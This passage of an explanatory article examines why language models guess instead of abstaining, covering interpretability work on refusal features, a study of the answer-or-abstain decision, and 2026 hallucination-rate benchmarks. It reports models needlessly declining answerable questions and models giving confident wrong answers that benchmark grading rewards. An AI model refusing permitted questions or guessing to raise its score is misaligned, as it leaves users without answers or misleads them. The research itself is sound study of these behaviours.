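The check still raised accuracy by one or two points when the penalty was zero, but this result is less informative because the researchers had changed the check. The instructions now told the models never to abstain, so the models chose the better of their two answers. The gain therefore came from the second attempt rather than from abstaining.

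The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models either misjudged their chances of being right or answered even when their confidence was too low.

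### Familiar names and missing details

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers a question. They found features (patterns of activity in the model that stand for particular concepts) that lead it to decline to answer. These features are active by default, but when the model recognises a name, other features suppress them and it answers.

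The model recognised Michael Jordan's name and answered when asked which sport he plays, but it declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they artificially activated the features for known names and answers, it replied that Batkin plays chess. This is good evidence that the features help cause the model's decision whether to answer.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a person's name but can't recall the requested fact about them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. The familiar name had apparently suppressed the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a correct title.

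The names of people and places appear in text much more often than most facts about them. If this mechanism is common, how often a name appears affects whether a model answers, and how often the fact appears affects whether the answer is right. The risk of hallucination would then be greatest for moderately well-known people and places rather than unknown ones. Li found that models often gave wrong founding years even for prominent entities, which fits this account, though years are also easy to make up.

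Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first token, they compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for a token that would begin an abstention. The difference correctly predicted about 98% of the time whether the model would answer or abstain.

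The model's lean towards answering also reflected whether the question had an answer. For a random pair of questions, one answerable and one not, the model leaned more towards answering the answerable one 81% of the time, on average. It still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. That share ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. The components that promoted answering built up their effect in the earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse it.

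That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that Claude refuses by default, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of question. Nguyen's team used questions with no definite answer, passages that lacked the answer, and problems with a necessary document removed. None of these directly tests whether a model abstains when asked for a rare detail about a familiar name.

More importantly for abstention, the models contained useful information that they didn't use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the activity of these components and decide whether the model should answer. The classifier was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning and abstained needlessly 2.5 times less often. The method also worked on unfamiliar benchmarks and on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. At least some guessing can therefore be avoided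 without teaching a model new facts.

### How often current models guess

The most recent figures come from a closed-book test that the company Artificial Analysis runs on new models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The questions are hard enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. The model is prompted to answer only if it is confident and is told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

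The company reports a "hallucination rate", which is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

The rate is a share of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. The table gives the rates on the current version of the test, with each model at its highest tested reasoning effort. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

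| Model | Date | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% applies to the other 42%, so it was wrong on about 5% of the whole test. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, which is over three times as many errors as Carbon made.

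Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for errors. Opus 5.5 scores higher if there is no penalty, but Carbon does if each error loses more than about 0.6 points. A model with a high rate can also have broad knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test.

The rate is an imperfect measure of guessing because it counts every wrong answer, including those the model had good reason to trust. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 90% of those right, and declines the rest. It has 8 wrong answers and 20 abstentions, so its rate is 8/(8 + 20), or 29%. When a model knows more, fewer questions are left in the denominator, so each error raises the rate more.

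The rate also depends on the choice of questions. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model in September, but the rate was 4% on the updated test a month later. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Small differences between models or between versions of the test therefore mean little, but the difference between 4% and 59% is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

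Rates have fallen since the test began, though not steadily. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. They also scored models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, and only three of 36 scored above zero, which is what a model would get by declining every question. On the updated test, Carbon scored 54 out of 100. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

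### Objections and replies

Critics of penalised scoring argue that people want answers and would abandon an assistant that often declined to give them. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about people, places and other entities, reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of its questions. The paper warns that abstaining too much limits a model's usefulness, and suggests that a model should at least tell users where to find the answer.

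Some abstention is wasteful. *Know2Guess* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B declined every question that had no knowable answer, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Other models of modest size did much better. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B declined 94% of the unknowable questions and only 4% of the answerable ones. A model that can tell the two kinds of question apart can therefore avoid constant guessing without refusing everything.

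The consistency check gives an idea of what users would lose. It reduced GPT-5's right answers by about 7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reductions were 10 and 19 points. Many users would accept that exchange for medical or legal questions, but fewer would for trivia. An open rubric lets users choose, but developers still have to pick a default because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something.

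Another objection is that estimating confidence takes extra computation. This is true of the consistency check, which needs two answers and a comparison for every question. Kalai and colleagues reply, in OpenAI's announcement of their work, that identifying a model's limits can take much less computation than answering accurately. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Nguyen's classifier supports their reply, since it uses activity that the model has already produced before its first word. However, the classifier requires access to the model's internals, and a model with partial knowledge is still the harder case.

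It is also unclear how much of the guessing comes from how models are scored. Kalai and colleagues show that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, and that models change their behaviour when a prompt states a penalty for wrong answers. They did not train one model to maximise accuracy and another to maximise a penalised score, so their experiment can't show how much benchmarks have shaped today's models.

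Some evidence points to other causes. AA-Omniscience prompts models to abstain if unsure, yet several gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on at least half of the questions they didn't answer correctly. A habit acquired in training could explain this, but so could a mechanism that triggers an answer when a name is familiar, even if the fact isn't known. Developers also face largely the same public benchmarks, so these alone can't explain why Google's rates are so much lower than OpenAI's.

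Google's results do show the trade-off expected from the scoring argument. In September, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate among leading models, but its accuracy was 5 points lower than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. A leaderboard that counted only accuracy would have ranked the newer model lower. Artificial Analysis also counts hallucinations in its overall index, and Argon's lower rate helped it score 23 points above the older model.

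In the latest version of that index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate another 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. For a model with Carbon's results, replacing an abstention with a wrong answer lowers the score about 1.4 times as much as replacing it with a right one raises it. Guessing therefore improves the expected score only when the model is more than about 58% likely to be right. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, except that the prompt recommends caution without stating the penalty.
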